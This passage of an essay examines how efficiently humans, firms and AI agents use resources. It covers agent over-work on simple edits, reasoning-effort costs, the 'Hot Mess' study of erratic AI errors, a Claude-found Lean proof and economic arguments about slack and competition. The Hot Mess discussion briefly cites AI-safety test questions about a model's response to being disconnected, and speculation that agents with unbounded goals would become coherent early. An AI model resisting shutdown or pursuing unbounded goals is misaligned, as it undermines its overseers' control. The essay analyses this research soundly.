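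Lieder and Griffiths's answer to two other critics, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, makes the theory even harder to refute. Davis and Marcus argue that a serious version of the theory must hold that people always make the best trade-off between effort and the quality of a decision, and that they plainly don't. Lieder and Griffiths reply that choosing the right amount of thought every time would take too much thought. A resource-rational person will therefore sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes overthink, and only her average performance counts. They also suggest that people may remember ten-digit numbers poorly because human memory suits the lives of their ancestors. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a critic has to measure performance over a wide range of situations and know which situations count.

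A model that assumes people are efficient and then fits their behavior is weak evidence that they are efficient. Measured shortfalls are better evidence of how much capable agents waste, though they also depend on the researchers having the limits right. On a planning task, people missed about a seventh of the available score, which shows that agents capable of building airliners can still be inefficient.

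Applying that fraction to other agents would be a mistake. It comes from one evolved species, and Lieder and Griffiths say that researchers have so far used these methods only on laboratory tasks with a simple, fully known structure. Lieder and Griffiths expect people to be least well adapted to situations that are rare, or where mistakes have few consequences for the person making them. People rarely choose a house or a career, and much of the result may arrive decades later, so they have little chance to learn from it. People may therefore look more efficient on short tasks with quick feedback than they are at pursuing long-term goals.

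### Limits that people can change

All of these comparisons treat the brain's limits as fixed. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, point out that people can change some of them. They write the limits at the next moment as

$$B_{t+1} = L(c_t, B_t, E),$$

where $B_t$ stands for the present limits, $c_t$ for what the person is thinking about now, $E$ for the environment, and $L$ for the way learning changes the limits. Practice can make it easier to do two tasks at once, apparently because the brain learns to handle them separately. People can also hold more in mind by grouping items together, though they then remember each one less precisely.

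Some limits may exist because they make learning easier. People can't follow two conversations at once, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. Musslick and Masís suggest this is because both conversations need the same language system. A separate system for each ear would remove the conflict, but what a child learned with one ear might not help the other. Since learning a language quickly is more useful than following two conversations, one shared system may be the better design. People more often need to recognize faces and objects at the same time, so separate systems may be worth having for those tasks.

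It is harder to say whether someone is using her mind well when her limits can change. Suppose a person takes 20 seconds to multiply two numbers in her head, and no other method would be faster for her today. Judged by her present limits, she wastes nothing. But 30 hours of practice would cut the time to ten seconds, and after 10,800 multiplications she would have saved as much time as she spent practicing. If she does 50 a day, that takes about seven months, and not practicing is wasteful. If she does one a day, it takes 30 years, and she probably has better uses for the 30 hours.

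Rats similarly give up immediate rewards to learn a task faster. A researcher who watched only the early sessions and assumed the rats' abilities were fixed would conclude from the lost rewards that the rats were not making the best use of those abilities.

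## How efficiently current AI agents work

Researchers who study AI agents can log how long an agent worked, which files it opened and how many tokens it used, whereas psychologists have to estimate how much effort a person's thinking takes. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that language models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token. These logs let researchers test whether agents match their effort to the task. By running agents on the same task many times, researchers can also test whether their mistakes get less erratic as models become more capable. So far, agents often do more work than a simple task needs, and the evidence on erratic mistakes is mixed.

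### Effort on simple tasks

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to give the second of two email links on a home page the same icon as the first. This takes a two-line edit. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes how a capable agent that has edited the site many times may still spend several minutes rereading the icon library, browsing the folders and working out the project's structure again. The edit is correct, but most of the work is unnecessary.

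To measure the excess, Yin and Feng give each run a cost: 1 point per second, 0.02 per token, 0.5 per use of a tool such as search, and 1.5 per file read in full. If $C_{\text{act}}$ is the cost of what the agent did and $C_{\min}$ is the cost of the cheapest series of steps that reliably works, the redundancy ratio is

$$\frac{C_{\text{act}} - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}.$$

A ratio of 0 means no excess, and a ratio of 4 means that the agent spent five times what it needed to.

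Yin and Feng built 121 editing tasks in simulated software projects. In 41, the agent has to change one place in one file. In another 40, it has to rename something in a few files. The last 40 require changes across a whole project, including one place that a text search can't find because the code there uses a different name. The instructions for 18 of these make the job sound small.

The main experiment compares scripted policies, not AI models. Every policy can make an edit once it has seen the relevant code, so the policies differ only in what they look at. One reads every file first. Another always searches, edits what it found and runs the tests. An adaptive policy reads the files its search finds and follows links from them if the task seems to involve several files. Yin and Feng's policy estimates the size of the task from the task's wording and at most one search, does the least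 that could work, and looks further only if a check fails.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average redundancy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 100% | 122.9 | 12.90 |
| Fixed routine | 66.9% | 17.2 | 1.29 (solved tasks only) |
| Adaptive search | 100% | 22.1 | 1.21 |
| Estimate, then expand | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |

The policy that reads everything has a ratio of 22.1 on the easiest tasks and 5.4 on the hardest. Yin and Feng acknowledge that this difference is partly arithmetic, because the policy does about the same amount of work on every task while the minimum is smaller for easy tasks.

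Even the best policy uses 55% more resources than the minimum on average, but much of this may not be waste, because the minimum is for an agent that already knows where every edit belongs, and a real agent has to find that out. It is more informative to compare the two policies that adapt and solve every task. Estimating first uses 16% fewer resources than adaptive search, so an agent that uses adaptive search on a similar mix of tasks could save that much by switching.

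Which policy is cheaper depends on the mix of tasks, though. Adaptive search is cheaper for changes across a whole project, because the other policy often starts too small and has to try again. Judging from the reported averages, adaptive search would be cheaper overall if such changes made up more than about 57% of the work. The mail sorter's best program similarly depended on how often letters arrived.

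The policy can work without very accurate estimates. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions so that it could no longer rely on familiar keywords, it underestimated 33% of the tasks instead of 15%, but it still solved all of them, and its average cost rose by only 8.7%. Recovering from an underestimate depends on a check that reveals when an edit is incomplete. When Yin and Feng removed the policy's ability to look further after a failed check, it solved only 85% of the original tasks. In a real project, an agent with poor tests could stop before the job is done and not detect the mistake.

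Yin and Feng also tested the policies on a live agent that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to edit an open-source library. Unnecessary reading was still a problem, but a milder one than in the simulation. Estimating first was again the cheapest and fastest policy, and it succeeded about as often as the others. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so this is weak evidence about how much agents waste now.

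*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of agents in actual use. Foster traces the problem partly to operating systems, which treat an agent like any other program. They can cap the memory or time an agent uses, but they have no way to relate that use to the value of the agent's goal, so someone still has to decide whether it is worth letting the agent continue.

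### When more thinking stops helping

Many AI models have a setting that controls how much they reason. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, has a "high" setting and a more expensive "xhigh" setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports results on an index that combines many tests. On xhigh, Neon scores 61 and costs \$6.44 per task. On high, it scores 60, the same as Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and costs less than half of Carbon's \$7.76 per task. The xhigh setting therefore costs at least 65% more than high for one extra point.

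A company might pay that for a bridge design, where a slightly better answer is worth a lot, but not for routine emails. More thinking can also come with worse answers. On GDP.pdf, a visual reasoning test, Neon scored 33.4% on high and 28.0% on xhigh. A single test could mislead, but *Gemini 4 Neon is a great model* (Copes, 2026) also concludes that xhigh is rarely worth the extra money. In Copes's small trial, Neon got every answer right but used a lot of thinking tokens on short tasks.

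An agent can choose its reasoning setting at each step instead of once for the whole job. Yin and Feng cite a 2026 system called Ares that does this and, in the best case, uses 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. Wherever such a saving is available, the extra tokens are waste for anyone who runs enough tasks to justify building such a system.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared long and short attempts at the same question. They generally asked models each question at least 30 times, then split the attempts at the median amount of reasoning for that question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The same was true on a programming test when they split attempts by the number of actions the agent took.

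The extra reasoning may still have been useful. A model may reason for longer on attempts where it starts badly, and stopping it early could leave it with a wrong answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy on science questions improved, but they also cite four studies from 2025 in which longer reasoning made performance worse. A fixed budget sets the same limit whether more reasoning would help or hurt.

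### Cheaper answers don't always take less computation

An AI may do the same work for less money because it uses fewer resources or because its developer charges less. On xhigh, Neon costs about 17% less per task than Carbon and scores a point higher, but it produces about 15% more output tokens. Artificial Analysis attributes the whole saving to token prices, which Google set 25% lower. Neon also finishes a task in about 21 minutes, compared with 36 for Carbon, because it produces tokens nearly twice as fast.

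On the high setting, Neon costs less than half as much as Carbon for the same score. Its price per token is only a quarter lower, so unless the discounts for reusing earlier text also changed, Neon must have used at least a third fewer tokens.

Prices can be misleading. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 60% of the cost, but only because Google was temporarily charging half price (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

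| Model | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, half price | 53 | \$1.99 | 62,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, full price | 53 | \$3.98 | 62,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | \$3.26 | 27,000 |

Argon produced more than twice as many tokens as Astra. At full price, it would cost about 22% more for the same work by the same model.

Token counts aren't a reliable measure of computation either, because a large model usually does more arithmetic per token than a small one. If Argon needs less than about 44% as much computation per token as Astra, it used less computation on output despite writing more. The price per token depends on that computation, but also on the chips, the electricity, how busy the developer's machines are, and the developer's profit margin, which it may cut to win customers.

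It is easier to show that AI work is getting cheaper for customers than to show that it uses less computation. As a coding agent, Neon scores 59 and costs \$6.86 per task, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 58 and costs \$15.47. Yudkowsky's thesis that developers will have highly optimized any powerful AI fits both models' high scores, but it doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 costs more than twice as much as Neon.

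### Consistent errors and erratic ones

An agent can also fall short because its mistakes are erratic. Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AIs will mostly fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" with no consistent aim. In a survey that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023, people judged more intelligent animals, humans, organizations and AI models to be less coherent.

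To study this in AI models, Hägele and colleagues split a model's error on a question into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

For example, suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times, and each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every answer is wrong, the error is all bias, and the error-incoherence is 0%. If 90 answers are right, the average is 0.9. The squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.10 = 90%. In this simple case, error-incoherence equals the proportion of right answers. It therefore rises as the model improves, until the model is always right and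 there is no error to divide.

Hägele and colleagues' main measure uses logarithms of probabilities instead of squared differences, but they got similar results with both. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All date from 2025 and are much weaker than today's best models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

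Across all the tasks, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Part of the reason could be that models reason for longer on harder questions, but Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

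The results for model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, though those results were very noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

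Larger models can be less erratic even when variance makes up more of their error. Suppose a smaller model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger model has a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10. Error-incoherence is 40% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one, although the larger model's variance is half as large. In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues say that both parts of the error fall as models get larger, so on these tasks larger models did become less erratic in absolute terms, even where variance's share of the error rose.

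Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers can also reduce erratic errors, but it takes more computation. With o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. In the yes-or-no example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.009 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.019. That is 81% less error for ten times the computation, so the original error is waste only if the improvement is worth the extra computation.

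An agent that acts in the world often can't average the results of repeated attempts. For example, it can compare ten drafts of an email, but it can't send all ten and average the replies.

### What "incoherence" measures

In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a user called RobertM argues that the study's technical definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model that almost never makes a mistake would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't show that an AI will be bad at pursuing a goal.

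RobertM also disputes the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent, saying that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Google's larger Gemma 3 models, for instance, were more coherent than the smaller ones on four of five groups of questions and slightly less coherent on the hardest group.

In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the study's authors agrees that the term was confusing and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. Another apologizes for the hastily written blog post but defends the paper, saying that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent and that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the three settings the paper highlights. But one of those two is the survey of people's opinions, which RobertM thinks should not count alongside experiments, and the other is the artificial task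 with the mathematical surface. The revised blog post calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and says the effect of longer tasks is the most robust finding.

One commenter distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to bring many parts together for some purpose. Google may have had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. Relative coherence is closer to an absence of waste, and error-incoherence doesn't measure it.

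Much like Bales, another commenter argues that a highly capable agent could reasonably remain somewhat incoherent, but adds that an agent with unbounded goals has more reason to reduce its incoherence early, since doing so would help it later.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that longer reasoning goes with more varied errors but offers a different explanation. A short argument may make only one or two answers to a question seem plausible, while a long one could support almost any answer. The question itself would then make longer attempts produce more varied answers, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but can't rule out this explanation.

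Some of Hägele and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On the science questions, error-incoherence was nearly the same for every size of Qwen3 and rose with reasoning length at nearly the same rate, even though the larger models were more accurate. But the rate differed between model families, so the questions probably don't explain everything. If the critique is right, the study is weaker evidence about how AI models work, but users who let a model reason for longer should still expect more varied mistakes.

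### A proof that shrank from 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof consisted of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, Lean's user community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the community's blog.

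Volunteers soon tried to shorten the proof. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument directly needed only 6.6% of it. The rest built the mathematics that the argument relies on, much of which nobody had put into Lean before. One project found that automatically deleting everything the final theorem never uses would remove at most about 8%, and it couldn't get the trimmed version to compile. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that a wider effort had removed about a fifth of the lines by November 26.

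By then, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude had posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code and the people suggested directions. Jay reports Sernau's explanation of part of the method, in which they replaced each definition with everything it stood for, turning the proof into one long, flat argument. They then looked for simplifications and packed the result back into definitions. This let them find cuts that spanned several files, which someone trimming one file at a time would miss. Some parts needed completely new arguments. For example, the new version omits a section related to Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

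At 76,000 lines against 17 million, the new version is about 220 times shorter, but the 76,000 excludes comments and blank lines. With those included, the new version has about 113,000 lines and is about 155 times shorter. Sernau's own comparison uses about 15 million lines for the original and gives a factor of about 200.

The computation needed to check the proof probably fell by much less. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. The short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer that already has Lean's standard mathematical library prepared. Neither the line counts nor these times measure how much computation Claude used to find the proofs. A long proof may take less work to find than a short one, because the prover can stop at the first argument that works.

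There is also no sign that Claude was trying to keep the first proof short. Its task was to prove the theorem, while Sernau's team set out to minimize the code and had a complete proof to start from. The extra length was a problem for anyone who wanted to understand the proof, since only one of the original files contained any comments. But an agent that only needed a checked proof might have wasted computation by shortening it.

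The case does show that small improvements can be a poor guide to how much more is possible. After removing a fifth of the lines, the volunteers had little reason to think that more than 99% could go. Small changes have also barely shortened a longer, more readable edition that Sernau's team posted. Dehaye, whose AI agent collected the figures, reports that volunteers merged more than 2,000 changes in that edition's first two days, yet it still had about 480,000 lines, and the number of definitions and results that the final theorem depends on had dropped by only 1.5%. Dehaye thinks the effort is stuck in a "local minimum", where no small change helps much and only a bigger one would.

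Even the 76,000-line version may be far from the shortest possible. When it appeared, a developer called jychang was writing another version with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, using a single agent on a \$100 subscription. By jychang's estimate, that version was about 70% complete at 35,000 lines. At that rate, the whole proof would have been about 50,000 lines long.

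## Spare capacity and the effect of competition

An agent that reads 20 files to make a two-line edit is doing too much. An idle agent is harder to judge, because it may be keeping capacity free for work that hasn't arrived yet. Economists have also long argued that competition drives out waste. If they are right, competition should make an agent efficient whether or not it tries to be, but an agent without rivals would have to make itself efficient.

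### Why an efficient agent leaves capacity idle

Suppose the crew at a repair shop works on one car at a time. Cars break down at random, some repairs take longer than others, and the crew takes the cars in the order they arrive. If the crew is busy for a fraction $u$ of its time, the simplest model in queueing theory says that a car spends an average of

$$\frac{1}{1-u}$$

repair times at the shop, counting its own repair.

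| Share of time the crew is busy | Average stay, in repair times |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Queues build up because the crew can't save idle time for later. If nobody comes in on Monday morning, the crew can't use those hours to work on the four cars that turn up on Tuesday.

To find the best amount of idle time, suppose one car arrives per hour on average. The shop pays \$80 an hour for the capacity to repair one car an hour, and proportionally more for greater capacity. Each hour that a car spends at the shop costs \$5 in lost goodwill. The shop does best with enough capacity for 1.25 cars an hour, which leaves the crew idle 20% of the time. It then pays \$100 an hour for capacity and loses \$20 an hour to delays. Cutting the idle time to 5% would save about \$16 an hour on capacity but add \$75 an hour in delays. The idle time is therefore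 a reserve that saves the shop money, though an accountant who measured only idle time might call it waste.

A larger agent needs proportionally less reserve. If 100 cars arrived per hour and capacity still cost the same per car, a single crew that worked 100 times as fast would ideally be idle only 2.4% of the time. Better predictions also reduce the reserve an agent needs. If cars came exactly on schedule and every repair took the same time, the crew could work without a break and no car would wait. An agent may also be able to fill its quiet periods with unimportant work that it can drop at once. A large, well-informed agent should therefore look busier than a small one, but it has reason to keep some capacity free as long as it can't fully predict its work and delays matter.

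Animals also have spare capacity. Biologists call the ratio of a body part's capacity to the greatest load it normally bears its safety factor. In 1984 Clinton Rubin and Lance Lanyon compared measurements from the limb bones of very different animals. The bones deformed by 0.2% to 0.3% during the animals' most strenuous activity, and permanent damage starts at about 0.7%, so the safety factor is more than two. The human pancreas has a much larger safety factor. In 1973 Eugene DiMagno and colleagues found that patients with a failing pancreas didn't pass abnormal amounts of undigested fat until the organ was producing less than about a tenth of the normal amount of fat-digesting enzyme.

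A big safety factor makes sense when loads are hard to predict, failure is disastrous, or the extra capacity takes little energy to maintain. A heavier leg takes more energy to swing at every step, so it is unsurprising that bones have a smaller safety factor than the pancreas. But the measurements alone don't show that either safety factor is the right size. Some of the pancreas's extra capacity may simply take so little energy that evolution never removed it.

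*Distinguishing Useful and Wasteful Slack* proposes a partial test for waste that treats slack as one of the things an organization produces. If the organization could keep the same output and slack for less money, it is wasting the difference. For example, a shop that pays \$110 an hour for the capacity its neighbor gets for \$100 is wasting \$10 an hour, even if both crews are idle a fifth of the time. The test doesn't show whether a fifth is the right amount of idle time.

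Companies with too little in reserve may not survive a bad year. Whittle (2003), in *Human Resource Slack as an Antecedent to Instilling the Entrepreneurial Mindset*, cites a study by Donald Hambrick and Richard D'Aveni in which bankrupt firms had less slack than similar firms that stayed in business. This may be partly because failing firms use up their reserves as they decline. Whittle also mentions Kone, the elevator maker, which keeps skilled workers through slow periods so it can take advantage of the next boom.

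### The argument that competition removes waste

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms could look as if they were making good decisions even if none of them were. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had gas stations. Eventually the only drivers still moving would be on that road, and an observer could predict this without assuming that any of them had planned it. Milton Friedman extended the idea in 1953. He argued that a firm that doesn't come close to maximizing its profits, whatever its methods, will tend to lose money and close, while one that does will have the money to grow. He concluded that economists can assume the firms they see are roughly maximizing profits.

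Alchian was more cautious about how good the survivors would be. A firm can survive on a profit far below the maximum, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. Luck further weakens competitive pressure, as in Christiano's imagined race between two projects, where a 5% handicap hardly mattered.

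Friedman's argument also requires good methods to spread. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. They differ a great deal, and bad ones go bankrupt, but a successful company can't make a copy of itself. When it opens a new division, the division may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. This may be why large differences in efficiency between companies last so long. Bankruptcy also provides little information, because it shows only that something was wrong with the millions of decisions that came before it.

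Software is much easier to copy than a company. The essay notes that people can copy a program such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, as often as they like, and each copy plays as well as the original. Competition between AIs could therefore spread good methods more faithfully than competition between companies does, but it would still favor only what helps an AI win customers or contests.

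### When markets reward accuracy

The selection argument is most likely to hold in financial markets, because traders who predict better take money directly from traders who predict worse. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob thinks the coin is fair. In each round, they both divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they believe, then share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the winning side.

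When the coin lands heads, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it shrinks by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in its logarithm is

$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.020,$$

so Ann typically has 99% of the money after about 230 rounds. If Bob thought the chance of heads was 59%, it would take her about 22,000 rounds. Markets may remove large errors fairly quickly and still tolerate small ones for a very long time.

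In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version of this result. If traders can bet on every possible event and are all equally patient, the ones who predict accurately end up with all the wealth, whether cautious or bold. Lawrence Blume and David Easley reached similar conclusions in 2006 and showed that when patience differs, a trader who spends too much of her wealth in every round can lose out to a less accurate trader who saves more.

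The same arithmetic applies if Ann spends the money on making her predictions. If she spends more than about 2% of her wealth on forecasts each round and Bob guesses for free, Bob will eventually own nearly everything. This kind of selection favors accuracy only when the gain is worth the resources it uses up, and an agent should decide when to stop thinking by the same test.

In earlier work from 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who follow fixed rules for saving and investing. They found that a trader with perfectly correct beliefs could lose to one who was mistaken. For example, a trader who knows the coin's true odds might bet everything on heads in each round because this gives her the highest average winnings. The first tails ruins her, while Bob still has money to bet. Sandroni's traders don't make such bets because they will do almost anything to avoid having nothing left to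 spend.

Blume and Easley's 2006 paper also shows that the result can fail when traders can't bet on everything. Someone who is too optimistic about an investment may save more to buy it, and the extra saving can keep them rich. Real markets don't offer bets on most events, so traders with wrong beliefs may last indefinitely. Even under ideal conditions, the theorems cover only predictions that affect trades, so a trading firm could forecast prices perfectly and still waste resources in other ways, such as heating an empty building.

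### Why wasteful firms survive

In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein argued that firms lose far more through poor management and lack of effort than economies lose by putting workers and machines into the wrong industries. He called the losses within firms X-inefficiency. Economists had mostly studied the other kind of loss, and assumed that each firm got as much as it could out of what it had. One well-known estimate put the loss from monopolies misallocating resources in American manufacturing at about a tenth of one percent of national income.

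One of Leibenstein's examples was a pair of oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For years, one had produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other. Then new managers took over the less productive refinery, and its productivity began to rise quickly with the same workers. The comparison is good evidence of waste, since changing the management probably cost little relative to the gain. But it is a single case, presumably chosen because the difference was so large.

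George Stigler replied in 1976 that Leibenstein had overlooked what the workers wanted. A refinery worker who takes a long lunch produces less for the owner but gains time off, so what looks like waste to the owner may be a good use of her time for a different goal. This objection limits what we can learn from firms about other agents. If X-inefficiency comes mainly from people who don't share the owner's goals, an AI with one consistent goal might have much less of it. An AI made up of many copies or modules could have more if their goals diverge.

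Richard Cyert and James March gave slack a more useful role in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, each of whom must get enough from it to stay. Organizational slack is whatever the firm gives them beyond that, such as higher wages than necessary or departments that grow without much scrutiny. As *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?* explains, the theory predicts that firms will build up slack in good conditions and shed it in bad ones.

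This resembles Simon's satisficing, in which a firm looks hard for savings only when it misses its profit target. The slack can help even if nobody planned it. If profits fall by 10%, a firm with overstaffed departments can recover some of the money by trimming them, while a firm that was already lean may have to close a factory. The overstaffing was wasteful in the good years but served as a reserve in the bad one, though cash in a bank would probably have been a better reserve. The theory also implies that tough competition makes firms remove slack they could have removed earlier, which suggests that weak competition lets them keep it.

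### Slack and innovation

A firm may also use slack to try things that might not work. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, tested this on 264 departments of two multinational companies. They asked managers how much their department's output would suffer over the next year if it lost 10% of its staff time or 10% of its budget. A department that could easily absorb the loss counted as having a lot of slack. They compared the answers with how much each department had innovated.

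*What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (Nohria and Gulati, 1997) reports that departments with moderate slack innovated most, and attributes this to two opposing effects. Slack gives a department the resources to run experiments that may fail, but too much makes it complacent, and it keeps funding bad projects.

The evidence that slack increases innovation is stronger than the evidence that too much slack reduces it. *A Review and Analysis of the Effects of Financial Slack* (Lewis, 2013) reports a criticism that the drop in innovation at very high levels of slack depends on a few unusual observations. More slack might help less and less without ever doing harm. The data also came from managers, and a manager who fears cuts has a reason to say that a 10% cut would be a disaster.

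Later research hasn't settled the question. *Does Slack Impact Innovation Productivity?* (2024) followed 449 manufacturers for six years and measured how much extra revenue they earned from extra research spending. It found the same rise and fall for uncommitted resources, such as spare cash, but mixed results for other kinds of slack. In *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack–Performance Relationship*, Carnes, Xu and colleagues also describe mixed evidence on whether slack improves a firm's overall performance, and suggest that the effect depends on whether the firm uses its slack to compete.

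This research is useful for understanding agents because it explains why too little slack does harm. Experiments use resources and often produce nothing, so someone who judged each one by its result would count most of them as waste. But an agent that eliminated all experiments would stop finding better methods.

### Improvements that strict competition can block

Intense competition can prevent some improvements altogether. In the Slate Star Codex post *Studies On Slack*, Scott Alexander imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye has three parts, which have to evolve in order, and it doesn't work until all three are there. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food. An animal with a complete eye would easily beat the others, but one with only the first part does slightly worse than one with none. If the fittest animals always win, the first part never lasts long enough for the second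 to appear.

Suppose a mutation makes an animal eat 1% more food and therefore have 1% fewer offspring. Under a population genetics model, it has about a 0.3% chance of spreading by luck through an entire isolated group of 100 animals, compared with 1% for a mutation that has no effect on the number of offspring. In a group of 1,000, the chance falls to about one in 24 billion, because luck matters much less in a larger group while the penalty stays the same.

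Too little competition would also keep eyes from spreading, because they would give an animal no advantage. A few animals might still acquire them by chance. Alexander concludes that evolution goes fastest somewhere in between, or perhaps when strict and relaxed periods alternate. The planet is invented, and Alexander says that on Earth each step toward an eye was probably useful by itself.

The essay suggests that Japanese carmakers had a similar experience. High tariffs after the Second World War protected companies like Toyota while they developed a better way to make cars, and American tariffs were low enough that their cars could later succeed abroad. Bell Labs and Xerox's research center produced the transistor and the graphical user interface while their parent companies had little competition. But Xerox wasn't the first to sell a personal computer. These successes also don't show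 how many protected companies achieved nothing.

One reader comments that slack helps only people who want to do something worthwhile with it. A scientist who can't lose her job might begin a difficult ten-year project, or she might play video games. In evolution, slack lets random changes survive longer, but in a laboratory its effect depends on what people choose to do with it.

A planning agent also has an advantage over evolution because it can foresee that a complete eye would be worth having and accept the disadvantages of the first two parts, though it still has to survive until it has the third. The essay points out that investors can support an inventor through years of losses in return for a share of the profits, while an animal cannot borrow against its descendants' success. An agent with savings or patient investors may therefore be able to make improvements that would ruin a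 poorer competitor.

Without that support, the owner of the delivery robot might never fix its dragging brake. Suppose customers switch permanently to another courier after a single day without service. The owner would then lose those customers by taking the robot off the road for repairs, and if every courier is in the same position, all their robots may go on dragging their brakes. For each owner the lost charge isn't waste, because fixing the brake would cost more than it gained. Yet strict competition makes the couriers as a group use more electricity than they need to.

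### Whether rivals must use all their computing power

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) describes a model in which competing AIs can do better by using less computing power than they have. Two players repeatedly show heads or tails. One wins a point when the coins match, and the other when they differ. Before the game starts, each player commits to a pattern that it will repeat forever. A player's computing power is the length of the longest pattern it can manage.

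Suppose the player who wants a match can manage two steps and repeats heads, tails. The other can manage three and repeats heads, tails, tails. Each wins three of every six rounds. If the second player has to use a three-step pattern, it can't do any better, because each of its steps meets heads and tails equally often. If it can use a shorter pattern, it can play tails, heads and win all six rounds, doubling its score while leaving a third of its capacity unused.

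The first player would then want to change its pattern too. Li and Deng prove that when players are free to use less than their full power, no pair of patterns is stable, because at least one player could gain a third of a point per round or more by switching. The player with the longer pattern could always shorten it and win every round, which would gain it more than a third of a point per round unless it already wins at least two-thirds of the rounds. If it does, the other player wins at most one-third, and could win at least two-thirds by reversing every choice.

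However, if both players must always use their full power, Li and Deng prove that in any two-player game with a finite list of moves, players whose powers are nearly equal but never identical can get closer and closer to a stable outcome as their power grows. If their powers are identical, some games, including this one, never settle, because each player can answer the other's pattern step by step.

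Li and Deng interpret the constant switching as a form of trade, and suggest that AIs which hold back computing power could make markets livelier. That is a big leap, because nobody exchanges anything in the coin game. They also say that holding back makes a player harder to predict, but their proof assumes a player who knows the opponent's pattern exactly. The players can't react to each other once they have started, and using more computing power carries no penalty. A player with access to real randomness could toss a fair coin each time, and no pattern would beat that player on average.

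In the model, a competitor with more power isn't always better off using all of it. An onlooker who saw the second player repeat a two-step pattern might think it was weak or badly designed, even though it was playing the best possible reply. In practice, rivals also have to pay for computing, which gives them another reason to hold some back.

### An agent with no rivals

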